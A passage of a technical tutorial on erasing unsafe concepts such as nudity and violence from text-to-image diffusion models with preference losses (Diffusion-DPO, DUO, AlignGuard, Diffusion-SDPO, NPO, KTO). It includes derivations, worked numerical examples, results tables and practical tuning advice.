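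The last step brings in the noise-prediction error. The true denoising step, given the finished image, is a Gaussian distribution, and so is the model's. When the two have the same spread, the KL divergence between them depends only on the squared distance between their centers, which is a multiple of the squared error in the predicted noise. For each step, then,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)}\right] = -w_t\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|_2^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t, t)\|_2^2\Big]$$

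The weight $w_t$ depends on the noise level, but in practice developers treat the weight as a constant and absorb it into $\beta$ along with the factor $T$.

### The final formula

Write $\Delta$ for the change in an image's noise-prediction error since the start of training:

$$\Delta(x_t) = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|_2^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t, t)\|_2^2$$

The Diffusion-DPO loss is

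$$L = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(-\beta\,\big(\Delta(x_t^+) - \Delta(x_t^-)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

With every term written out, the quantity in the inner brackets, called the margin here, is

$$m = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^+)\|_2^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t^+)\|_2^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^-)\|_2^2 + \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t^-)\|_2^2$$

A negative margin is good. It means that the error on the safe image has fallen relative to the error on the unsafe one.

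The formula in the DUO paper has a sign error. Park and colleagues group the last two terms in a bracket preceded by a minus sign, but inside it they print a plus instead of a minus before the reference model's error. The sentence after the formula gives the correct sign. If code followed the printed version and the reference error on the unsafe image were 0.110, the margin would be −0.220 before any training. At $\beta = 100$, the loss would then start below one billionth, and the model would learn almost nothing.

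Papers also differ in where they put the constants. Some halve each error, which makes a $\beta$ of 1,000 equivalent to 500 in the formula above, and others write the factor $T$ separately. The same value of $\beta$ can therefore mean quite different things in different papers.

Flow-matching generators such as FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 predict a velocity, the direction from the image towards the noise. Their standard sampling adds no randomness between steps, so there are no step probabilities to compare. *Linear-DPO* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) rewrites sampling as a random process with the same distribution of images at every noise level. This gives the same loss, with velocity errors in place of noise errors. Few-step models are harder because their noise-prediction error is no longer a reliable proxy for likelihood.

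### A worked example

Suppose the program has drawn one timestep and one noise sample, and the errors, averaged over the noise's components, are as follows.

| | Preferred image | Dispreferred image |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model's error | 0.120 | 0.110 |
| Fine-tuned model's error | 0.118 | 0.116 |
| Change ($\Delta$) | −0.002 | +0.006 |

The margin is −0.002 − 0.006 = −0.008. At $\beta = 100$ the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.8) = 0.371$, and at $\beta = 500$ it is $-\log \sigma(4) = 0.018$. At the start of training the two models are identical, so the margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2 = 0.693$ for any $\beta$.

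The formula includes the reference errors because some images are harder to denoise than others. In this example, the fine-tuned model still has a slightly larger error on the safe image than on the unsafe one, but the loss is low because it depends on how much each error has changed from the reference error for the same image.

### What beta does during training

The gradient of the loss shows how each pair changes the weights. Writing $E^+$ and $E^-$ for the fine-tuned model's errors on the two images, it is

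$$\nabla L = \beta\,\sigma(\beta m)\,\nabla\big(E^+ - E^-\big)$$

Li and colleagues read this as ordinary fine-tuning with a variable weight. Each update lowers the error on the preferred image and raises it on the dispreferred one, and the factor $\beta\,\sigma(\beta m)$ sets the size of the update. For the margin in the example, the weights are:

| $\beta$ | Loss at $m = -0.008$ | Weight at the start | Weight at $m = -0.008$ |
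|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.371 | 50 | 31 |
| 250 | 0.127 | 125 | 30 |
| 500 | 0.018 | 250 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 0.0003 | 500 | 0.3 |

With a large $\beta$, a pair influences the model more strongly at first, but its influence fades sooner. With $\beta = 1{,}000$, the pair has almost no influence once the margin reaches −0.008, whereas with $\beta = 100$ it still has more than half its initial influence. This earlier fading is how a larger $\beta$ keeps the model near the reference in practice.

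The starting weight is exactly $\beta/2$, so a larger $\beta$ makes the initial push undesirably strong. Park and colleagues therefore divide the learning rate by the same factor they raise $\beta$ by, using $3 \times 10^{-4}$ at $\beta = 100$ and thus $6 \times 10^{-5}$ at $\beta = 500$. Under plain gradient descent, the first steps would then be equally large, but by the time the margin reached −0.008, the steps at $\beta = 500$ would be about a seventeenth the size of those at $\beta = 100$.

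Park and colleagues train with Adam, which divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so a constant factor such as $\beta$ largely cancels out. Lowering the learning rate at high $\beta$ therefore makes the early steps smaller instead of keeping them equal. Some of DUO's better preservation at high $\beta$ on Stable Diffusion 1.4 may come from the lower learning rate. Their Stable Diffusion 3 runs isolate the effect of $\beta$ better because they use a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$ for all five values.

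Li and colleagues object to using one constant, $\beta$, to control both the size of the updates and how soon they fade. This forces developers to use tiny learning rates, around $10^{-8}$ when they train the whole model, and the updates fade before the model has learned to refine image details. Their alternative, Linear-DPO, removes $\beta$ from the factor that multiplies the updates and replaces the sigmoid with a linear function that never quite reaches zero. It also slowly updates the reference model toward the trained one. They tested it on general human preferences, where it beat earlier variants of Diffusion-DPO. Both changes might be undesirable when removing unsafe content, because the early fading and fixed reference preserve the rest of the model.

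### The limit of small beta

As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, $\sigma(\beta m)$ stays close to one half for any realistic margin. At $\beta = 1$ it is 0.500 at the start and 0.498 at a margin of −0.008. Every pair then keeps the same weight however well the model has already separated its two images, and the method becomes plain gradient descent on the error of one image and plain ascent on the error of the other. (Park and colleagues' appendix has ascent for the preferred image and descent for the dispreferred one, which is correct if one thinks of likelihood instead of error.)

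Descent can lower the error on the preferred image only to zero, but ascent can raise the error on the unsafe image without limit, so training can wreck the model while making the unsafe image ever less likely. When Park and colleagues tried the small-$\beta$ limit, image quality fell somewhat and images of unrelated things changed too. Rafailov and colleagues saw a language model degenerate when they left out the weighting.

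A large $\beta$ slows this process but doesn't end it. When people vote on pictures, their votes are usually split. If three out of four prefer the first of two pictures, the best-fitting reward gap is $\log 3$, about 1.1, and training settles there. In erasure, the safe image is always preferred by construction, so the loss keeps falling as the margin widens, and no finite margin minimizes it. In the derivation, the KL penalty determines where the model ends up, but in practice it mostly determines how fast the model moves. This may be partly why Park and colleagues found in early experiments that the penalty alone didn't protect the rest of the model, and added a separate term that holds the output on pure noise steady.

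### When both errors rise

The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. Here is the earlier example next to a second outcome in which the two errors rise by 0.002 and 0.010.

| | Preferred error | Dispreferred error | Margin | Loss at $\beta = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.120 | 0.110 | 0 | 0.693 |
| First outcome | 0.118 | 0.116 | −0.008 | 0.371 |
| Second outcome | 0.122 | 0.120 | −0.008 | 0.371 |

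In the second outcome, the safe image is harder for the model to produce than it was before training, but the loss is the same. The loss would also be the same if the errors had risen by 0.050 and 0.058. A developer who watches only the loss can't tell whether the model is learning to produce the safe image or getting worse at producing both images.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Diffusion-SDPO*, where they tracked the two errors separately while fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO on a large set of human preferences. Both errors tended to rise as the margin widened, and over 2,000 steps the images became oversaturated and distorted. Language models have the same problem. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists more than ten papers on DPO's tendency to drive the probability of both answers towards zero.

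*Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a toy problem in which valid data points lie on a simple surface and one region of that surface is preferred. Training with DPO moved the model's samples off the surface. For an image generator, the equivalent is output that no longer looks like a proper picture. A developer might accept such output in response to unsafe requests, but not when the problem spreads to the safe half of the pair.

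Fu and colleagues trace the problem to the way the two gradients interact. Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients of the two errors with respect to the weights. A small step of size $\eta$ that descends on the first and ascends on the second changes the preferred image's error by about

$$-\eta\,\big(\|g^+\|^2 - g^+ \cdot g^-\big)$$

If the gradients are perpendicular or point in opposing directions, the product $g^+ \cdot g^-$ is zero or negative and the preferred error falls. If they point in similar directions and $g^-$ is sufficiently longer, the preferred error rises, because changes that make the model worse at the unsafe image also make it worse at the safe one.

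This is a concern for closely matched erasure pairs, because two nearly identical images with the same added noise will probably give similar gradients. The shared parts cancel only if the two gradients are about equally strong. As training raises the error on the unsafe image, its gradient tends to grow, since the gradient of a squared error is proportional to the error. It then outweighs the safe image's gradient, and training starts to raise the error on content the two images share. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect for DUO's pairs.

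### Diffusion-SDPO's remedy

Fu and colleagues keep the loss but multiply the dispreferred image's gradient by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, which they recompute at every step. The preferred error doesn't rise, to a first approximation, as long as

$$\lambda \le \frac{\|g^+\|^2}{g^+ \cdot g^-}$$

When the product in the denominator is zero or negative there is no conflict, and $\lambda$ stays at 1. Computing this bound exactly makes a training step about 70% slower. So they use a shortcut, replacing the gradients over all the weights with the gradients at the network's output, which are just the errors in the predicted noise, $e^+$ and $e^-$:

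$$\lambda_{\text{safe}} = (1 - \mu)\,\frac{\|e^+\|^2}{e^+ \cdot e^-}$$

The constant $\mu$, between 0 and 1, is a safety margin that makes up for the approximation. The approximate version adds almost no time. The mathematical guarantee covers only the exact version with very small steps, so the support for the approximation is experimental. In two models, Fu and colleagues found that it gave values of $\lambda$ close to the exact ones once they had tuned $\mu$.

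With the safeguard, the error on the preferred images fell early in training and stayed low. Automatic metrics for image quality and prompt fit scored the safeguarded model higher than plain Diffusion-DPO in an average of 68% of comparisons on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 55% on SDXL. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, however, fine-tuning on the preferred images alone did about as well as training with the safeguard, so the dispreferred images added little. On SDXL, the same fine-tuning made the model worse, while training with the safeguard improved it.

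The effect was largest on FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter model. GenEval and DPG-Bench test whether an image contains what the prompt asks for, and ImageReward predicts how people would rate it.

| Model | Learning rate | GenEval | DPG-Bench | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.66 | 85.75 | 0.99 |
| Diffusion-DPO | $10^{-5}$ | 0.23 | 58.97 | −0.78 |
| Diffusion-DPO | $10^{-7}$ | 0.66 | 85.78 | 0.99 |
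| Diffusion-DPO with safeguard | $10^{-5}$ | 0.71 | 86.36 | 1.11 |

Plain Diffusion-DPO ruined the model at the higher learning rate and barely changed it at the lower one. Fu and colleagues report no results between these two rates, which differ by a factor of 100, so a well-chosen middle value might have narrowed the gap. Still, the collapse suggests that reusing settings from a smaller model is risky.

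### Whether the remedy suits erasure

Fu and colleagues tested their safeguard on general human preferences and on image editing. There seems to be no published test of it on removing unsafe content, and it may not carry over unchanged, because in their experiments the error on the dispreferred image also fell, though more slowly than the error on the preferred one. This is fine when both images are acceptable, but in a model trained to remove unsafe content, it would mean that the model had become better at denoising the unsafe image.

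For example, suppose there are only two weights, with $g^+ = (1, 0)$ and $g^- = (2, 1)$. The error on the safe image rises if $\lambda$ exceeds its bound, which is 0.5. The error on the unsafe image rises only if $\lambda$ exceeds $g^+ \cdot g^- / \|g^-\|^2$, which is 0.4. Only values between 0.4 and 0.5 make the unsafe image harder to produce without harming the safe one. With $\mu = 0.9$, the setting that Fu and colleagues chose for Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, $\lambda$ would be 0.05 and both errors would fall.

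The usable range narrows as the two gradients become more alike. In general, its lower end is $\cos^2\phi$ times its upper end, where $\phi$ is the angle between the gradients, so $\mu$ has to stay below $1 - \cos^2\phi$ for the unsafe error to rise. Closely matched pairs, which are otherwise the best kind for erasure, would therefore have the narrowest range.

Fu and colleagues suggest raising $\mu$ when the error on the preferred images drifts upwards and lowering it when the margin stops widening. For erasure, a developer would also have to check that the error on the unsafe images stays above the reference model's. The program already computes all four errors for the loss, so this check only requires recording them separately.

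## Adapting the loss so that only the unsafe content goes

Wallace and colleagues designed Diffusion-DPO for pairs of images generated from the same prompt. In erasure, the safe and unsafe images usually come from different prompts, so the developer has to choose which text to give the model while it denoises them. The loss also covers only the paired images, and Patel and colleagues warn that suppressing the unsafe image can therefore change content that should stay. DUO and AlignGuard both start from this loss but handle the two problems differently.

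### Which text the model reads

The noise-prediction error depends on the prompt $c$. It is usually lower with a caption that fits the image than with a misleading one, because a fitting caption helps the network separate the image from the noise. The change in error since the start of training, $\Delta(x_t, c)$, therefore also depends on $c$.

Training changes the model most directly for prompts similar to $c$. If the developer uses only the word "naked", the model could learn to react to that word alone, and it would then share the weakness of the prompt-based erasers.

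DUO's published loss does not include a prompt, and Park and colleagues also leave the cross-attention layers untrained. Text enters the network only through those layers, so training them could lower the loss by linking the word "naked" to features of clothing, while the network could still draw a naked figure in response to other words. With these layers frozen, the adapter can only change how the network processes image features, whichever words led to them. *Diffusion Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2024), an early workshop version, described the goal as unlearning visual features instead of prompt-dependent parameters.

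Freezing the layers makes the adapter less dependent on the prompt's wording, but not independent of it. The features that reach the trained layers are already influenced by the prompt, so an adapter could still learn to respond to the patterns one wording produces and miss those from another. In tests by DUO's developers on Stable Diffusion 1.4, about one in ten images generated under attack still showed nudity. NAVER Cloud's *Putting a stop to dangerous imagination* (2025), an account of DUO from the company where several of its developers worked, therefore overstates the method's reliability when it claims that the model cannot generate harmful content however a user phrases the prompt.

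The layers that DUO trains help draw every picture, including harmless ones, whereas UCE can change a word's effect and leave most of the network unchanged. Park and colleagues acknowledge that DUO's choice of layers makes it harder to preserve the rest of the model, and their retention term is meant to offset this.

### AlignGuard's two terms

Each pair in AlignGuard's training data comes with two captions, an unsafe one, $c^-$, and a safe rewrite, $c^+$. Liu and colleagues apply the preference loss once with each. The first term uses the unsafe caption for both images, as CePU does:

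$$L_{\text{align}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(-\beta\,\big(\Delta(x_t^+, c^-) - \Delta(x_t^-, c^-)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

This is the part that erases. When a user asks for something unsafe, the model should favor the safe picture.

On its own, however, this term trains the model to disobey. Take one of the captions that Liu and colleagues give as an example, a gun near a puddle of blood. Its safe partner might show flowers near a puddle of rain. The model then learns to answer a request for a gun with flowers, and after thousands of such pairs it may follow prompts less closely in general. The second term repeats the comparison with the safe caption:

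$$L_{\text{con}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(-\beta\,\big(\Delta(x_t^+, c^+) - \Delta(x_t^-, c^+)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

Here the caption describes the preferred, safe picture, so following the prompt also means producing the safe picture. AlignGuard minimizes the unweighted sum $L_{\text{align}} + L_{\text{con}}$.

Suppose that at $\beta = 100$ the margin under the unsafe caption has reached −0.008, so the first term of the loss is 0.371. Judged by that term alone, training would appear to be going well. But if the margin under the safe caption has moved the wrong way, to +0.004, the second term contributes 0.913, up from its starting value of 0.693. The next updates will then tend to correct the model's response to the safe caption.

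Liu and colleagues tested the second term by training Stable Diffusion 1.5 without it:

| Training | Inappropriate probability (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.51 | 69.77 | 33.52 |
| Unsafe-caption term only | 0.16 | 74.82 | 30.78 |
| Both terms | 0.07 | 70.96 | 32.32 |

The second term improved all three measures. Compared with the original model, the first term alone worsened FID by 5.1 points and the CLIP score by 2.7 points. With both terms, each was about 1.2 points worse. The paper's text describes FID falling and the CLIP score rising without the second term, which is the reverse of its own table, but the table is the version that fits the authors' conclusion.

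The second term was meant to improve image quality, so the gain in safety is more surprising. One possible reason is that the term makes the unsafe image less likely under harmless text too, so the model can't succeed just by reacting to unsafe words. Another is that each update uses twice as many comparisons. Liu and colleagues give only one result per version, so the gain could also be due to chance, although a drop from 0.16 to 0.07 is large.

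AlignGuard relies on captions, but its effect doesn't seem limited to the concepts it was trained on. Liu and colleagues wrote 8,000 more prompts around 200 concepts absent from the training data. On these, the inappropriate probability fell from 0.41 to 0.06 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.45 to 0.06 for SDXL. Training on thousands of different captions probably makes a model less likely to learn a shortcut based on one word than training on DUO's single-word prompts would. No published experiment isolates the effect of the choice of text by training the same model on the same pairs with no prompt, with the unsafe prompt and with both prompts.

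### Why the safe caption doesn't protect everything

The second term is still a preference between two images, so it too misses damage that raises the error on both equally. It also covers only captions made by rewriting something harmful. A prompt for a bowl of fruit or a city map has no counterpart in the training data, so the model's response to it can drift without changing the loss.

Results on a larger model suggest that this matters. With the same two terms, FID on SDXL worsened from 68.90 to 75.20, an increase about five times as large as on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

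A retention term compares the fine-tuned model directly with the original and penalizes any difference, even one that does not affect the preference between two pictures.

### DUO's retention term

Because DPO's own protection wasn't enough, Park and colleagues added a penalty on changes to the model's output when the input is pure noise:

$$L_{\text{prior}} = \|\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_T) - \epsilon_\theta(x_T)\|_2^2, \qquad x_T \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

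The full DUO loss is

$$L_{\text{DUO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(-\beta\,\big(\Delta(x_t^+) - \Delta(x_t^-)\big)\Big)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{prior}}\big]$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. In the paper's formula, the penalty is inside a bracket preceded by a minus sign, which would reward the model for drifting away from the original. The plus sign here matches the paper's description of the term's effect. Anyone implementing the printed formula has to correct both this sign and the one in the preference margin.

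The penalty is the squared difference between the two models' predictions on fresh noise at the last timestep. It requires no extra images or captions.

The retention term protects the model's drawing ability by keeping its output the same on noise rather than on the training images, where this constraint would conflict with the preference term. Halfway through the schedule, for example, the naked figure is still partly visible in the noisy unsafe image $x_t^-$. If the fine-tuned model had to match the original's prediction on this image exactly, the two models would have the same error and $\Delta(x_t^-)$ would be zero. The retention term would then prevent the change that the preference term is meant to produce. The safe image has a milder form of the same conflict, because training is supposed to lower its error.

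Pure noise avoids the conflict because it contains no picture. NAVER Cloud explains that random noise carries no information about which image is preferred, so the model can keep its old output on noise without preserving unsafe content.

The penalty probably helps in two ways. First, generation starts from pure noise and the early steps set the coarse layout and colors, so a model that keeps its first prediction tends to begin each picture as before. Second, the same weights handle every timestep, so a change that badly damages the whole network is likely to show up in its output on noise. Park and colleagues don't test these explanations separately.

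The argument depends on leaving the prompt out, because noise accompanied by the word "naked" carries information about the coming picture. It would also fail for a generator that makes its whole picture in one step from pure noise, since keeping that step unchanged would keep the unsafe picture. Fine detail, which the model adds at later timesteps, gets only indirect protection.

Park and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 to forget nudity, with and without the loss term, and attacked both versions with Ring-A-Bell. At similar defense success rates, the models trained with the term stayed closer to the original on harmless prompts. The difference was largest at small $\beta$, where the model trained without the term produced pictures for COCO captions that were too degraded to recognize, while the one trained with it still produced plausible ones. This is strong evidence that DUO needs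 the term at low $\beta$, though Park and colleagues tested only this attack.

### How beta and the retention term work together

No finite margin minimizes the preference loss in erasure, so $\beta$ alone mostly controls how quickly the model moves away from the original model. Adding a retention term can give training a stopping point.

A simple example shows how. Let $s$ be the amount by which training has widened the margin in the right direction, so that $m = -s$, and suppose that reaching $s$ costs a retention penalty of $1{,}000\,s^2$, with $\lambda$ already included. The total loss is

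$$-\log \sigma(\beta s) + 1{,}000\,s^2$$

Training settles where the push from the preference term equals the pull from the penalty:

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta s) = 2{,}000\,s$$

The two balance at $s = 0.012$ when $\beta = 100$, at 0.007 when $\beta = 500$, and at 0.003 when $\beta = 2{,}000$. A larger $\beta$ therefore keeps the model closer to the original, even after very long training.

At the start, the two models are identical and the penalty has no effect. Its effect grows as the output on noise drifts, while the effect of each pair shrinks as the margin widens. With a small $\beta$, the effect of each pair shrinks slowly and the model changes more, which fits the finding that the retention term mattered most when $\beta$ was small.

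In real training, the penalty won't stop the network from widening the margin if it can do so without changing its output on pure noise. The ordering in the example can also reverse. At $\beta = 10$, the push is so weak relative to the fixed penalty that training settles at 0.0025. A developer who makes $\beta$ very small while keeping $\lambda$ fixed could therefore end up with less erasure.

### Choosing beta

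Park and colleagues trained DUO on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with $\beta$ set to 100, 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000, then plotted the defense success rate against 1 − LPIPS on harmless prompts. For nudity, the curve had a sharp bend. Lowering $\beta$ at first added a good deal of protection and changed harmless pictures little. Past the bend, lowering it further added little protection, and the model quickly lost other abilities.

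Park and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of 500 for a model behind a web service, where attackers can only submit prompts, and 250 for a model that anybody can download, where attackers have the weights. Attackers with the weights can use the model's gradients to search for an input that restores the unsafe content, and the researchers found this hard to block unless the attack's output became badly corrupted. They infer that the model has to lose the unsafe features altogether, which requires a larger departure from the original model.

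These values come from one model, one concept and one training set-up, in which the learning rate changed along with $\beta$. They transfer poorly even to violence on the same model, for which Park and colleagues report a steeper trade-off. Lowering $\beta$ from 500 to 250 for nudity left FID almost unchanged, at 13.65 and 13.59, compared with 13.52 for the original model. Lowering it from 1,000 to 500 for violence raised FID from 13.37 to 18.28. Their example images for violence also use 500 against the prompt-only attack and 1,000 against the attack on the weights, the reverse of the recommendation for nudity. A developer should therefore repeat the sweep for each new concept.

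### The adapter's rank

The size of the LoRA adapter also limits how far the model can change. Liu and colleagues varied its rank for AlignGuard on Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Rank | CLIP score | FID | Inappropriate probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.87 | 68.68 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 32.32 | 70.96 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 31.91 | 73.42 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 30.99 | 77.67 | 0.03 |

Each doubling of the rank made ordinary pictures worse on both quality measures. Safety improved only up to rank 8, so rank 16 reduced quality further without making the model safer. The safety gain from rank 4 to rank 8 may also be smaller than it looks. The same classifiers flag 6% of images generated from harmless COCO captions, so a score of 0.03 on unsafe prompts may partly reflect plainer pictures that trigger fewer false alarms.

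Liu and colleagues trained rank-4 adapters for 2,000 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. Each adapter took about 2 hours to train for Stable Diffusion and 18 hours for SDXL on a single graphics card. DUO uses rank 32 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with much higher learning rates and only a few hundred pairs. The right rank evidently depends on the rest of the set-up, so a rank that suits one method may not suit the other.

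### Comparing whole distributions

DUO's penalty checks the model at a single noise level. A broader approach would keep the whole distribution of harmless pictures close to the original, and the noise predictions offer a way to do it. For a noisy image $x_t$, the best possible noise prediction is

$$\epsilon(x_t) = -\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t)$$

The gradient on the right, called the score, points in the direction that makes the noisy image more probable. If two models have the same score at every noise level, they generate the same distribution of images, so matching their noise predictions is a way to match their distributions. DUO's retention term is the special case that uses only the last timestep.

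*Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026) applies this principle to erasure itself. Given the name $y$ of an unwanted concept, it trains the model to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, y) - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t)\|_2^2$$

The new model's prediction when prompted with the name then matches the original model's prediction with no prompt. If this succeeds, the name carries no information about the picture (their mutual information is zero). An earlier method, SDD, used the fine-tuned model's unprompted prediction as the target, which can shift as training changes the weights. The frozen original model gives a fixed target and keeps the new model's abilities closer to the original's. But the method still starts from a word, so Park and colleagues' objection to prompt-based erasers applies to it too.

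*Preference-Calibrated Optimization with Score-Level Distribution Alignment* (ICML 2026) introduces POSDA, a method based on a preference objective. According to the abstract, existing methods optimize proxies for the unlearning goal and protect the rest of the model only through surface-level constraints on its weights or outputs. POSDA instead constructs a reward that measures the goal explicitly, and it aligns score distributions to prevent the model from drifting. The abstract reports better erasure and preservation than existing methods for objects, artistic styles and unsafe content, but gives no figures.

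The first criticism applies to DUO and AlignGuard. Their losses measure errors on a fixed set of training images, so a low loss doesn't guarantee that newly generated images will be safe. The second criticism is less clear-cut, because a noise prediction is both an output of the model and, up to a known factor, a score, so constraining one also constrains the other. In practice, the constraint's effect depends on which noise levels, images and prompts it covers.

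### Setting up a training run

No published experiment has varied all these settings together, so the following order is partly a matter of judgment:

1. Choose the text and the trainable layers. If each pair has an unsafe and a safe caption, use both of AlignGuard's terms. If the pairs come from a single word, freeze the cross-attention layers as DUO does.
2. Add a retention term before tuning anything else, because the best $\beta$ depends on it.
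3. Start with a large $\beta$, such as 2,000, and lower it in steps at a fixed learning rate. Stop at the bend, where protection levels off and harmless pictures begin to change quickly.
4. Adjust the adapter's rank last, starting small.

During each run, the program should record the errors on the safe and unsafe images separately, because Fu and colleagues showed that both can rise while the loss falls.

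| Symptom | What to change first | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The training prompts still produce unsafe images | Lower $\beta$ | DUO's sweep |
| The training prompts are clean, but other wordings produce unsafe images | Freeze the cross-attention layers or use more varied captions | How text enters the model |
| Harmless pictures no longer match their prompts | Add the safe-caption term | AlignGuard's test |
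| Harmless pictures are distorted | Add or strengthen the retention term, then raise $\beta$ | DUO's test |
| Errors on both training images keep rising | Lower the learning rate or raise $\beta$ | Experiments on general preferences |
| Unsafe output is as rare as on harmless prompts, but quality is poor | Lower the rank | AlignGuard's rank test |

If the model gets worse only at harmless look-alikes, the loss settings are probably not the cause. After removing violence, a developer can test for this by asking the model for ketchup or strawberry jam, which resemble blood, as NAVER Cloud did. A larger $\beta$ would preserve the jam only by also preserving some of the blood. The look-alike pairs that Park and colleagues suggested are a more promising remedy.

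## Erasing when there is no natural safe counterpart

A picture of a naked person has a natural safe counterpart, the same person dressed, but a picture of a chainsaw has none. A developer could pair it with a handsaw, an empty workbench or a person holding nothing, and each choice would train the model to respond differently when a user asks for a chainsaw. A painter's style raises the same problem, because no other style is the obvious replacement. Patel and colleagues call preference losses ill-defined for objects and point out that DUO and AlignGuard were not tested on any.

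When unsafe content has no natural safe counterpart, one option is to drop the preferred image from the loss. Another is to label images one at a time instead of in pairs. Researchers first developed both methods for language models.

### Dropping the preferred half

Negative preference optimization (NPO) comes from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, who wanted language models to forget parts of their training data. They took the DPO loss and left out the term for the preferred answer. Let $\rho = p_\theta(x^-)/p_{\text{ref}}(x^-)$ be the probability of the unwanted output under the fine-tuned model, relative to the reference model. The loss is

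$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(-\beta \log \rho)\big] = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 + \rho^{\beta})\big]$$

Plain gradient ascent minimizes $\log \rho$ instead, which falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. The NPO loss can't fall below zero, because $\rho^\beta$ is never negative. Its gradient is the gradient of plain ascent multiplied by a weight, $2\rho^\beta/(1+\rho^\beta)$, which shrinks as the model forgets:

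| Probability relative to the original ($\rho$) | Loss under plain ascent | NPO loss, $\beta = 1$ | NPO weight, $\beta = 1$ | NPO weight, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.386 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.191 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 0.001 | −6.91 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.67 |

Under plain ascent, the gradient weight is always 1, so an example that the model has already forgotten keeps changing the parameters as strongly as before. With NPO at $\beta = 1$, such an example has almost no further effect. At $\beta = 0.1$ the effect fades much more slowly, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes plain ascent.

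NPO's fading weight slows the model's movement away from its original parameters. Zhang and colleagues proved this for a simple classifier whose training examples overlap very little. The distance from the original parameters grows in proportion to the number of training steps with plain ascent, but only logarithmically with NPO. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) instead attributes NPO's stability to the lower bound on the loss. That bound alone doesn't keep the model in place, because no finite change minimizes the loss, just as no finite margin minimizes the two-sided loss.

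They then tested NPO on Llama-2-7B-chat, which they had first trained on invented biographies of 200 authors. When they tried to remove 1% of the biographies with plain ascent, forgetting was best at the sixth update and then got drastically worse, and the model's other abilities collapsed. When they tried to remove 10%, only NPO combined with a retention term achieved meaningful forgetting while largely preserving those abilities.

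The same change works for images. Replacing the log-ratio with the change in noise-prediction error, as in Diffusion-DPO, gives

$$L = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(x_t^-)\big)\Big]$$

Training raises the error on the unwanted image, but pushes less strongly as that error grows. With $\beta = 500$, the push falls to 9% of its initial strength once the error has risen by 0.006.

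This loss no longer specifies what the model should draw instead. The model could draw a handsaw, a blurred workshop or random static and still lower the loss, provided that the chainsaw became harder to denoise. The full ambiguity of a single unwanted image also returns. The two-sided loss at least penalizes an increase in the error on the preferred image, all else being equal, but here only a retention term can do that.

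In the language-model tests, the retention term improved forgetting as well. Raising its weight from 0 to 2 made the model's answers more like those of a model that had never seen the biographies, but a weight of 5 was too high. The answers about forgotten authors were fluent but wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retention term preserved the form of an answer while NPO removed the facts. Ideally, an image generator prompted with the erased word would likewise produce a coherent picture of something else.

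### Labelling images one at a time

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) needs only a label marking each output as desirable or undesirable. It is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. In *KTO* (2024), language models trained on these labels performed as well as or better than models trained on preference pairs.

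Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, adapted the method to image generators as Diffusion-KTO. In the notation used here, with constants absorbed into $\beta$, it maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[U\Big(w(x_0)\,\big(-\beta\,\Delta(x_t) - Q_{\text{ref}}\big)\Big)\Big]$$

The label $w$ is +1 for a desirable image and −1 for an undesirable one. The reference point $Q_{\text{ref}}$ estimates how far the model has moved overall. The program computes it from unrelated examples in the same batch and sets any negative value to zero. A desirable image counts as a gain only if its likelihood has risen by more than $Q_{\text{ref}}$.

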